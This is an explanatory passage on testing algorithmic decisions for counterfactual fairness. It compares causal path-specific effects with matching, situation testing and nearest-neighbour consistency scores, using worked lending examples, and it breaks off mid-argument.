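# Causal and Matching-Based Tests of Counterfactual Fairness: When Comparing Similar People Can Measure Path-Specific Effects

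## What do counterfactual fairness, path-specific effects and matching mean?

A decision about a person, such as a loan, job offer or university place, is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received the same result had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. To check this, researchers build a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what affects what, and use it to work out what would have happened to that person. Matching, an older statistical technique, compares the outcomes of people from different groups who have similar recorded features, and it doesn't require a causal model. The two techniques can give different answers to what seems like the same question, mostly because a protected attribute can affect a decision through more than one path. Race might affect a loan decision because the loan officer reacts to it, or because it has already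 affected the applicant's credit history. A path-specific effect is the part of a group difference that comes through some of these paths and not others.

Suppose a lender approves 78% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. A regulator, a judge or the lender's compliance office must determine whether that is discrimination. The lender sorts applicants into a high or low credit band, M, before deciding. A is the protected attribute, with A=1 for the disadvantaged group and A=0 for the advantaged group. Y is the decision, with Y=1 for approval.

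| | A=0 | A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in the high band | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Approval rate in the high band | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Approval rate in the low band | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Overall approval rate | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The last row follows from the others. For A=0 it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, and for A=1 it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50. A smaller share of disadvantaged applicants reach the high band, and the lender also approves them less often within each band. The lender's lawyers will emphasize the difference in bands, while its critics will emphasize the difference in approval rates within them. Some critics will also ask why the bands differ.

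The numbers in the example above are made up, but real ones can look similar. CNN's *The nation's largest credit union rejected more than half its Black conventional mortgage applicants* (Tolan, Ash and Marsh, December 2023) found that Navy Federal Credit Union had approved more than 75% of White applicants and less than 50% of Black applicants for new conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022. CNN also compared similar applicants. According to Our Weekly's *significant gaps in lending to black white borrowers* (2023), Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be denied as White applicants with the same income, debt-to-income ratio, property value, down payment and neighbourhood characteristics. A law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the lending and reached the opposite conclusion. In a statement published by Navy Federal, a partner at the firm said the gap shrinks to less than 1% after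 controlling for "all relevant factors", and attributed the remainder to things like income verification and incomplete applications. Both sides compared similar applicants but disagreed about which features make two applicants similar, and more data alone would not resolve that disagreement.

### Causal models and interventions

The causal approach makes this choice explicit. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which set out the standard, starts from a structural causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this model, U is the set of unrecorded background factors and V is the set of recorded variables. F is a set of functions, one for each recorded variable, that produce the variable from its direct causes and the background factors that affect it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects gives a causal graph,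 in which the arrows may not form a loop.

A graph for the lender needs four variables. The protected attribute A has an arrow to the credit band M and another to the decision Y. M has an arrow to Y, which makes it a mediator: A affects it, and it affects the decision. Background covariates C, such as age, have arrows to both M and Y. In equations:

M = f_M(A, C, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, C, U_Y)

The loan table leaves out C, as if every applicant had the same value of it. No arrow enters A. If no hidden factor links A to the other variables either, A causes the whole 28-point gap, directly or through other variables. If something did cause both group membership and the decision, part of the gap would be a spurious effect.

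An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from looking at the people who happen to have that value. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) shows the difference with an invented system for firing teachers. The system may treat teachers unfairly for having weak classes, and the school's neighbourhood affects both the strength of the class and the firing decision. In poor neighbourhoods the system fires 1% of teachers with weak classes and 2% of those with strong ones. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% and 6.75% respectively. But 80% of the weak classes are in poor neighbourhoods and 80% of the strong ones are in rich neighbourhoods, so the overall firing rate is 5.8% for both kinds of teacher. If an intervention gave every teacher a weak class, the rate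 would be 13%. If it gave every teacher a strong class, the rate would be about 4.4%. The equal overall rates therefore don't show the bias against teachers with weak classes.

### From one person's record to a counterfactual

Interventions describe what would happen across a population, while a counterfactual concerns one person about whom something is already known. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction (inferring the person's background factors from their record), action (changing the attribute) and prediction (recomputing everything downstream of the attribute, using the inferred background factors).

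The supplement to their paper includes a causal model simple enough to work through by hand, in which a recorded feature X is the sum of the attribute and one background factor, X = A + U. An applicant with A=1 and X=3 must have U=2. Changing A to 0 and keeping U at 2 makes X equal 2. A model that scores people by U gives her 2 in both worlds, while one that scores them by X gives her 3 in the real world and 2 in the counterfactual one. Usually the record does not determine U exactly, so both U and the recomputed X have a range of possible values with probabilities attached.

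With this in hand the definition is short. Let Ŷ be a model's score, let X be the recorded features other than A (C and M, for the lender), and let Ŷ(a) be the score a person would get with A set to a. The score is counterfactually fair if, for all features x and every attribute value a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every score y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. In words: take a person with these features, from this group. Each possible score must be exactly as probable for that person with the attribute changed as with the attribute left alone. Both sides of the equation have the same facts after the bar, because both concern the same person. Those facts serve as evidence about the background factors and do not stay fixed in the hypothetical world. If being in the other group would have given this person a better credit band, the better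 band goes into the calculation.

Any score built only from variables that A does not affect is therefore counterfactually fair. For the lender, these variables include C and the background factor U_M, but generally not M.

Deleting race from a model's inputs therefore also does not make the model fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour without using race will overcharge members of that race. If the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate is γU, then a regression of accidents on X and A gives the score (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. The race term cancels the part of the colour preference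 that race produced. So the insurer needs race as an input to price fairly, which conflicts with the common view that a fair model should ignore race.

Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals because an average can hide effects on them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a population in which half the people get Y = A and the other half get Y = 1 − A. Half the population gets the good outcome whether the attribute A is set to 1 or 0 for everyone, so the average effect of A is zero, even though each person's outcome depends entirely on it.

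Claims about individuals can't be fully checked, because no one ever sees a person's result in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. Different sets of equations can also agree with all the data, even data from experiments, while implying different counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues concede this and advise treating such models as provisional. They argue that writing an assumption down as an equation at least lets others challenge it. That seems right, but a verdict of "counterfactually fair" is still only as reliable as the causal model behind it. The test used in practice also depends on that model. As *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, an analyst uses the model to generate a counterfactual record for each person, runs the predictor on the original and counterfactual records, and calculates the share of negative predictions that turn positive and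 the share of positive ones that turn negative.

### Following some paths and not others

Counterfactual fairness lets everything downstream of the attribute change. People often want to let only some of it change, which requires a second argument in the notation. Y(a, m) is the decision a person would get if we set their attribute to a and their credit band to m. M(a) is the credit band they would have if we set their attribute to a. Y(a′, M(a)) is therefore the decision they would get with the attribute set to a′ but with the credit band they would have had under a.

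For a disadvantaged applicant, Y(0, M(1)) is the decision she would get if the lender treated her as a member of the advantaged group and she kept her actual credit band. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such expressions nested potential outcomes, and there are four of them when the attribute has two values. It classes the two that mix values, Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), as cross-world terms. According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025), no real experiment can observe them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) explains that this is because the experimenter would have to test the same people twice, under both conditions.

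The mixed terms are useful all the same, because they split an effect in two. For a disadvantaged applicant:

Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The first bracket is the direct effect, where the band stays at its actual value and only the lender's treatment of the attribute changes. The second is the indirect effect, where the treatment stays the same and the band changes. Pearl connects the direct effect to American employment law, citing a 1996 ruling in which the test was whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race or sex the same way, with everything else the same.

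But "everything else the same" can mean two things. An analyst could fix the band at one level for everybody, or leave each person at the level they would naturally have. Pearl calls the first a controlled effect and the second a natural effect. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, where the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it does have one if everyone takes aspirin. Natural effects also depend on the baseline, because average direct effects can differ according to whether the mediators take the values they would have if people belonged to the disadvantaged group or the advantaged group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) makes this choice explicit by using one subscript for the baseline and a separate condition for the group under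 study.

A path-specific effect generalises this to any set of routes. The analyst decides which arrows of the graph carry the new value of the attribute and which carry the old. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Within departments the rates were roughly equal, but more women had applied to the most selective departments. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own will call it an allowed mediator, W, meaning a variable through which group differences are acceptable. The path-specific version of counterfactual fairness then requires Ŷ(a′, W(a)), where the attribute changes but the department does not, to have the same distribution as Ŷ(a, W(a)) for a person with given features.

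Loftus and colleagues add a second mediator, funding (G), which sex affects unfairly and which also depends on department. The expression becomes Ŷ(a′, G(a′, W(a)), W(a)). Department stays as it was, funding changes in response to the new sex but with the original department, and the score depends on the new sex, the resulting funding and the original department.

Makhlouf and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case, in which twelve people apply for a job. Education is an allowed mediator, while having a mechanical hobby is a proxy for being male. The survey's table lists every hypothetical outcome. If all twelve were men, the employer would hire nine. If they were women for the direct path and the hobby path, but kept the education each would have had as a man, the employer would hire eight. The path-specific effect is 8/12 − 9/12, or −1/12. Real data never include these hypothetical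 outcomes, so researchers have to estimate them from what was recorded.

### Matching

Statisticians dealt with missing outcomes in medicine and social policy long before anyone applied the problem to lending software. A patient either takes the treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes, Y(1) with treatment or Y(0) without it, is always missing. Matching fills in the missing outcome using similar people from the other group. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) defines matching broadly, as any method that tries to give the treated and untreated groups the same distribution of covariates. It describes four steps: choosing a measure of closeness, matching people by it, checking how similar the resulting groups are, and comparing outcomes. Keeping outcomes out of the first three steps prevents an analyst from choosing the match that gives the result they want.

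The strictest way to match people is to require exact agreement on every feature, but this often leaves few matches. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs who agreed exactly on six categories. Most analysts therefore accept near matches. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each treated person with the closest untreated one, sometimes with a limit on how far apart they may be. Another option is to match on the propensity score, the probability that a person with given features receives the treatment.

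For the lender, exact matching on the credit band is easy, since there are only two. The matched difference in a band is the approval rate of disadvantaged applicants minus that of advantaged applicants in the same band:

E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]

It is −0.1 in the high band and −0.2 in the low band. These figures can be read as effects of the attribute only under two conditions. The first is overlap, meaning that both groups appear at every level of the matched features. The second is exchangeability, meaning that among people with the same matched features, the two groups would on average have had the same outcomes if given the same value of the attribute. Exchangeability can fail if there is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that affects both a matched variable and the decision. Stuart is not very worried about hidden factors in general, because matching on recorded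 features also balances unrecorded ones to the extent that they are correlated.

Stuart is much stricter about variables the treatment may have affected, and says to leave them out of the match. This is easy in a drug trial, because patients have a history before their first dose. But race and sex are present from birth, and nearly everything a lender records comes later, so they may have affected it. Loftus and colleagues describe a matched pair as "counterfactual versions of each other" only for features that the attribute does not affect. In the model X = A + U, a person with X = 3 has U = 2 if they are in the disadvantaged group and U = 3 if they are in the advantaged group. Matching on X therefore pairs two people who differ in U, the only part of X that the attribute did not produce.

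Analysts match on such features anyway, because a credible causal graph is hard to obtain. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, deliberately does without a graph and pairs applicants with their nearest neighbours on merit. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) shows the problem with ignoring the links between features, using a loan applicant aged 27 with an income of 65,000. If the applicant's sex is changed but the income is not, the counterfactual test becomes indistinguishable from the requirement to treat similar people similarly. For the lender, comparing people within a credit band leaves out any effect of race on the band itself. That is a mistake if the question is the total effect of race on approval, but an auditor who wants only the direct effect has a reason to hold the band fixed.

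## What does a nearest-neighbour consistency check measure?

Most checks that compare similar people go back to one principle, that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put it into mathematical form. Researchers call it individual fairness, to distinguish it from group fairness, which compares the approval rates of whole groups. The condition is

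D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. M is the decision rule, and Mx is the set of probabilities it gives person x, for example a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. On the right, d is a distance between the two people themselves, which someone has to define for the decision at hand. With the simplest choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, the left side is just the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, the lender can give one of them a 70% chance and the other 80%, but not 85%. Two applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance, whichever groups they belong to.

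A rule that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues let the lender choose whichever rule meets it with the smallest loss to the lender. They leave the distance to others, suggesting that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public. They call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Zemel, Wu and colleagues, including Dwork, went further in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), saying that the approach to some extent reduces the problem of making fair decisions to that of finding a fair distance.

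The condition allows approval rates to differ between groups, up to a limit. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap can be no larger than the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance people in one group would have to move for that group to look like the other. In the earlier lender example, 70% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group are in the high credit band, so 30% of one group would have to change bands. If the distance is 0 within a band and 1 between bands, the condition allows a gap of up to 30 points, which the lender could produce by approving everyone in the high band and no one in the low one. The lender's actual gap is only 28 points, but it still fails the condition because it approves 90% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants in the high band, who are at distance 0 from each other. If the distance between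 bands were 0.4, the largest gap allowed would be 12 points.

Dwork and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when groups lie far apart. In a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to a minority. Everyone falls into a low-credit or a high-credit cluster under the distance metric, and the low-credit cluster contains 90 of the minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. A lender that wants to get rid of the minority can show the low-credit cluster a hostile advertisement that drives customers away. Although it treats similar people identically, it loses most of its minority business and only a tenth of everyone else's.

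### The consistency score

Zemel and colleagues wanted a number that an analyst could compute from a model's predictions. For each person, they find the k people with the most similar features, average those people's predictions, and compare the average with the person's own prediction. The consistency score is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

where n is the number of people, ŷᵢ is person i's prediction and j runs over person i's k nearest neighbours. A score of 1 means that every prediction equals the average of its neighbours' predictions. The 2013 paper prints the formula slightly differently, adding up the neighbours' predictions inside the bars and dividing by k only at the end. Taken literally, that version gives a model that approves everyone a score of 0.2 when k is 5, and a model that refuses everyone a score of 1. The documentation for AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness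 measures, once repeated the printed version and now averages the neighbours.

Here is the calculation for five loan applicants, with income as the only feature and k = 2. A decision of 1 means approval.

| Income (thousands) | Decision | Two nearest neighbours | Neighbours' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 32 and 35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0 | 30 and 35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 1 | 32 and 30 | 0 | 1 |
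| 60 | 1 | 63 and 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 60 and 35 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 2 and average 0.4, so the score is 0.6. The score may be this low simply because the lender approves everyone who earns at least 35,000, since any cut-off that runs through a cluster of people lowers the score. Raising the cut-off to 50,000 would give a score of 0.8 rather than 1, because each of the two highest earners needs a second neighbour, and the closest one available earns 35,000.

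The calculation doesn't use race. If the applicants on 30,000 and 32,000 are Black and the one on 35,000 is white, the lender may be favouring white applicants. If the races are swapped, the lender may be favouring Black applicants. The score is 0.6 in both cases. Zemel and colleagues measured the gap between groups separately, as the difference between the groups' average predictions, and reported it alongside the consistency score.

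The score can still respond to unequal treatment when the two groups are mixed together in the data. Suppose the two groups of loan applicants in the credit-band example are the same size, and a model gives each applicant the approval rate for their group and band (0.9, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3). Suppose also that each person has enough neighbours to reflect the mix of people in the band. The neighbours' average is then about 0.86 in the high band and 0.37 in the low band, and the consistency score is about 0.93. The racial gaps of 10 points in the high band and 20 points in the low band therefore lower the score by less than 0.07, while an ordinary income cut-off lowered it by 0.4 in the five-person example. Someone who saw only the 0.93 could not tell that race had anything to do with the shortfall.

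### Comparing neighbours from both groups

Situation testing uses nearest neighbours too, but it keeps the groups apart. It began as a legal method, which *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes as comparing pairs of similar people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned it into an algorithm for searching a database of past decisions. For each person in the disadvantaged group, the algorithm finds the k most similar people in the same group and the k most similar people in the other group, and calculates

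(approval rate of the k nearest people with A=1) − (approval rate of the k nearest people with A=0).

If the difference is significant, the algorithm labels the person's record as discriminatory. Luong and colleagues then train a classifier on the labelled records to learn where discrimination tends to occur. To prevent a new model from learning the same discrimination, they change the decisions on the labelled records before training it.

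For the lender with two credit bands, the calculation gives the same matched differences as exact matching on the band, −0.2 in the low band and −0.1 in the high band, if there are enough neighbours for the rates to stabilise. With only five neighbours on each side, reversing one decision would change the result by 0.2. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, point out that courts want evidence that rules out chance, which is a reason to compare several people on each side rather than one pair. They also object that the basic test ignores how the protected attribute affects the other features, and they offer a version that uses a causal model.

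### A segregated town

A made-up town shows how much the results of the two checks can differ. Five Black residents live at one end and five white residents live at the other, 12 kilometres away. Each group has incomes of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand. A lender refuses every Black applicant and approves every white one.

An analyst runs a consistency check using address in kilometres, income in thousands and straight-line distance. A Black resident earning 40,000 is 10 units from Black residents earning 30,000 and 50,000, and 12 units from the white resident who also earns 40,000. With k = 1, everyone's nearest neighbour lives at the same end of town and received the same decision, so the score is the maximum of 1.

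Now the analyst records the addresses in miles. The two ends of town are about 7.5 miles apart, so the nearest neighbour of each Black resident is the white resident with the same income. Each resident's prediction differs from their nearest neighbour's, so the score is 0.

| Number of neighbours (k) | Score with address in kilometres | Score with address in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
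| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 (everyone else) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The lender's decisions are the same throughout, and the gap in approval rates is always 100 points.

Situation testing gives −1 for every Black resident, in kilometres or miles, with any number of neighbours from one to four. But it can also depend on the unit of distance, because the white neighbours it uses live at the other end of town and a careful analyst might refuse to match people who are more than, say, 11 units apart. This limit leaves no white neighbours in kilometres and one for each Black resident in miles. An analyst with no matches at least knows that the data are insufficient, whereas a consistency score of 1 looks like evidence of fairness.

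### Choosing the features, distance and number of neighbours

The analyst first has to choose which features to include. If address is left out, each Black resident has a white neighbour with exactly the same income, and the score with one neighbour is 0. Adding race as a heavily weighted feature would bring the score back to 1. Dwork and colleagues list redlining, the practice of denying services to particular neighbourhoods, among the things their condition prevents, but the condition does so only if the distance doesn't treat people from different neighbourhoods as far apart.

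Some researchers try to remove the differences between groups before looking for neighbours. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, find the directions in which the groups' average features differ and delete those directions from the data. In the segregated town the group averages differ only in address, so this would delete address and leave income. The consistency check would then catch the lender. The same step could delete a difference that a lender is entitled to consider, so using it involves a judgement about fairness, even though it looks like data preparation.

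Analysts also have to put the features on a common scale. One standard method is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the result doesn't depend on whether distances are in kilometres or miles. But this gives a typical difference in address the same weight as a typical difference in income, without any argument that the two are equally relevant.

The check also depends on how distance is measured. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use straight-line distance and five neighbours for simplicity, but say that a good choice generally takes deep knowledge of the case. Five is also the default in AIF360. Other methods learn the distance. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight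 each feature should have in a situation test. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) instead uses people's answers about which of two individuals is more similar to a third. Zemel and colleagues let their model learn a different set of weights for each group. On a dataset for predicting income, the feature whose weight differed most between men and women was whether the person had never married, and it counted for more among women. Separate weights can help if the same record means different things in different groups, but they also mean that two women can be at a different distance from each other than two men with the same differences between them. A distance learned from past decisions or human judgement can also inherit any bias in them.

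Using more neighbours usually brings in less similar people. For one model, Zhao and Ng report an average consistency of 0.893 with five neighbours, 0.876 with ten and 0.866 with fifteen, so two auditors could give the same model different scores without either making a mistake. Auditors could instead count everyone within a fixed distance as a neighbour. That avoids comparing people whose incomes differ by 25,000, but it can leave some people without any neighbours. In one of Zhao and Ng's medical datasets, a quarter of the people in the test set had none. Errors in the recorded features also change who counts as a neighbour.

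### What the average hides

Even with a sensible distance, a single average is a poor guide to how any one person was treated. Suppose a lender approves 999 of 1,000 applicants and refuses one whose five nearest neighbours were all approved. If five other people have the refused applicant among their own neighbours, the score falls from 1 to 0.998. In the five-person example, the applicant on 35,000 gets the opposite decision from both neighbours and the two highest earners get the same decision as both of theirs, but the published score would be 0.6 for the whole group. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that *Beyond Consistency* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2025) criticises the score because averaging can obscure the individual fairness it is supposed to measure, and because the score is sensitive to the choice of distance. The paper's remedy starts with the difference between each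 person's prediction and the average of their neighbours' predictions, before averaging over the population.

Zhao and Ng's local predictive consistency builds on this. They give closer neighbours more weight, use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and report the share of people whose difference exceeds a tolerance. They also add the squared differences to the quantity a model minimises in training, which pushes the model to give neighbours similar predictions. On the income data, a stronger penalty raised average consistency, measured as Waller and colleagues do, from 0.893 to 0.947. On data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, it rose from 0.880 to 0.990.

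They prove that if every pair of neighbours meets a version of Dwork and colleagues' condition, each person's difference from the neighbourhood average must be small. The reverse isn't true, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. For example, an applicant with a predicted approval chance of 0.5 might have two equally close neighbours, one Black at 0.1 and one white at 0.9. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the applicant's difference is 0, even though the neighbours are 0.8 apart. Zhao and Ng therefore also measure the gaps between pairs of neighbours. In the same experiments, the average gap fell by 25% on the income data and by 68% on the reoffending data, so the improvement can't all be due to cancellation.

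The two ways of scoring individuals often identify different people as inconsistently treated. Zhao and Ng found only a modest correlation between their scores and Waller and colleagues' on the income data, and almost none in many of their tests on the reoffending data. One reason is that predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cut-off. A person's score also depends on who else is in the dataset. Zhao and Ng's method compares a person with no neighbours to themselves, which automatically gives them a perfect score, and the paper reports how many people this affects. Comparing predictions also leaves out how certain they are. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can look fair on its predictions even when they are less certain for one group than another.

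Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, want measures that keep evidence of harm to individuals and also show how the harm is spread across groups. Breaking the consistency score down by group doesn't achieve this for the lender with two credit bands, because the formula takes absolute values and so counts being treated better than one's neighbours the same as being treated worse. The average difference from the neighbours is about 0.065 for both disadvantaged and advantaged applicants. Keeping the sign would show that every disadvantaged applicant is below the neighbourhood average and every advantaged one above it. But in the segregated town, with address in kilometres and one neighbour, even the signed differences are all zero. Zhao and Ng accept that a model can have strong local consistency and still produce systematic disparities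 between demographic groups.

### Two meanings of "matching"

Researchers use "matching" for both kinds of check, and "we compared similar individuals" could describe either. A consistency score measures a model's smoothness, or how little its predictions change between people with slightly different features. A model that predicts the same thing for everyone is perfectly smooth. This can be worth having, since an applicant might reasonably complain if a trivial difference in income turned an approval into a refusal. Smoothness is a property of the model and the chosen distance, and researchers could calculate it even if the population had only one group.

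Comparing similar people across groups, as in situation testing, estimates the matched difference. Only this kind of matching can estimate an effect of A, as swapping the group labels shows. If every Black applicant in the data were relabelled white and every white applicant Black, with features and decisions unchanged, an effect of race would change sign, and so would the matched difference. The consistency score would not change, as long as race isn't one of the features.

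The matched difference can still be an effect only if overlap and exchangeability hold. If the features include address, the segregated town has no overlap, because no Black resident shares an address with a white one. If income is the only feature, every Black resident can be matched to a white resident with the same income, and the difference is −1. That difference is the effect of race on the lender's decisions among people with the same income only if nothing else about the two ends of town would have led the lender to decide differently.

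## Does passing a matching check show that a decision is counterfactually fair?

A matched difference compares different people, while counterfactual fairness compares the same person under different values of the protected attribute. Loftus and colleagues argue that the two are similar when the protected attribute does not affect the matched features. If Dwork and colleagues' distance uses only such features to decide who is close enough to match, then individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, resembles counterfactual fairness, with matching in place of a causal model. Even then, individual fairness constrains every pair of people, including two from the same group, while matching uses only the closest pairs.

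### When the attribute does not affect the matched features

Suppose an auditor of the lender matches applicants on age, C, which race does not affect. Each person's recorded decision is the one they get with their actual attribute, so the matched difference at age c is

E[Y | A=1, C=c] − E[Y | A=0, C=c] = E[Y(1) | A=1, C=c] − E[Y(0) | A=0, C=c]

If exchangeability holds, Y(0) has the same average in both groups at that age. The advantaged applicants then show what would have happened to the disadvantaged ones, and the right-hand side becomes

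E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1, C=c]

This is the average total effect of race on disadvantaged applicants aged c. It includes any effect of race that runs through their credit band, because the two people in a pair can have different bands. In the loan table, where everyone has the same C, it is the whole 28-point gap.

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define a decision as fair to a protected group if this kind of average is zero across the whole group. To estimate it, they matched people on all the other recorded features, which in their income data included working hours. They acknowledge in a footnote that the results probably represent direct effects rather than total effects.

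Exchangeability can fail even for traits that people have from birth, because a hidden common cause can link the trait to the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, mention China's one-child policy, which affected mainly urban areas and shifted the sex ratio there towards boys. If a lender favoured applicants born in cities and the auditor did not record birthplace, part of the urban advantage would appear in the matched difference as an effect of being male.

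Under exchangeability, a counterfactually fair decision has a matched difference of zero at every age, so a difference clearly different from zero shows a violation. If the groups differ only because of A, the auditor does not need to match, because a counterfactually fair decision must have the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* and point out that it gives a simple way to catch an unfair model.

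### Why a zero average is not enough

A matching check can detect a violation of counterfactual fairness but cannot rule one out. Loftus and colleagues describe a population in which half the people get Y = A and the other half get Y = 1 − A. This population would pass the check, even though changing any person's A would change their decision.

A lender could produce this pattern by sending each applicant at random to one of two loan officers, Smith and Jones. Smith approves every disadvantaged applicant and refuses every advantaged one, and Jones does the opposite.

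| Officer | Approval rate, A=1 | Approval rate, A=0 | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Jones | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose an auditor matches applicants on age and finds no difference in decisions between racial groups at any age. Overlap and exchangeability hold, so the average effect of race is zero at every age. But every applicant could still have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

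Whether this lender violates the formal definition of counterfactual fairness depends on whether the file names the officer. If it does, the officer is one of the features x. An applicant who saw Smith has a 100% chance of approval in one group and no chance in the other, so the decision is unfair by the definition. An auditor who matched on officer as well as age would also have found the problem. If the file does not name the officer, each applicant has a 50% chance of approval in both worlds, and the decision satisfies the definition as written.

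The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper includes a stricter version, in which a person's two results must be equal with probability 1, and this lender fails it either way. They prefer the looser version, partly because they are unsure whether adding independent randomness to a prediction would itself be unfair. That doubt is reasonable for a model with a little noise, but it is a poor defence of Smith and Jones, where the randomness only determines the direction in which the lender discriminates.

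Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless argue that anyone can turn a score that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. Their proof treats the score itself as the background factor U. The score has the same distribution in both groups, as a background factor should, and a rule that reports U does not change when A does.

Silva (2024), who helped devise counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that Rosenblatt and Witter's proof relies on mistaking a mathematical construct for a real cause. For any score with the same distribution in every group, a critic can write down a causal model that fits the data and makes the score unfair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves and that their result can fail when someone else supplies it. An auditor can't choose the model,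 because it has to describe the world the applicants live in, so Silva's objection seems decisive for auditing.

### Scores that use only unaffected variables

A model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove this with the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Whatever a person's record implies about their background factors, changing A does not change C, because no causal path leads from A to C. The model's recomputed inputs, and therefore its score, stay the same.

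An auditor who matched on those inputs would find a difference of exactly zero, but could have settled the question just by reading the list of inputs. This shortcut works for a model's score, Ŷ, but not for the decisions of human loan officers, who may respond to things that no one recorded.

The rule is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. The car insurer's price uses both race and colour, yet it is fair because their effects cancel. The rule can also leave a modeller with few or no usable features. In their example of predicting success at law school, Kusner and colleagues judge that race and sex have affected both the entrance exam scores and the earlier grades, so no recorded feature qualifies.

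The modeller also has to know which features A affects. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) study cases where the data and background knowledge fix the direction of only some of the arrows in the graph. Their algorithm sorts features into those that A definitely affects, those it definitely doesn't, and those it might. They find that if nothing else in the graph causes A, a modeller can achieve counterfactual fairness as well as if the whole graph were known. They assume that there are no hidden common causes.

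### When the attribute does affect the matched features

Auditors usually match on variables such as credit band, and a decision can pass this kind of check perfectly while seriously violating counterfactual fairness. Suppose the lender in the loan table stops using discretion, approving everyone in the high band and refusing everyone in the low band. The matched difference is then zero in both bands, and the consistency score is 1 with band as the only feature. But approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 40% for the disadvantaged group.

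If no hidden factor links race to the band, 70% of the whole population would be approved if everyone belonged to the advantaged group, and 40% if everyone belonged to the disadvantaged group. At least 30% of people would therefore be approved if they belonged to the advantaged group but refused if they belonged to the disadvantaged one.

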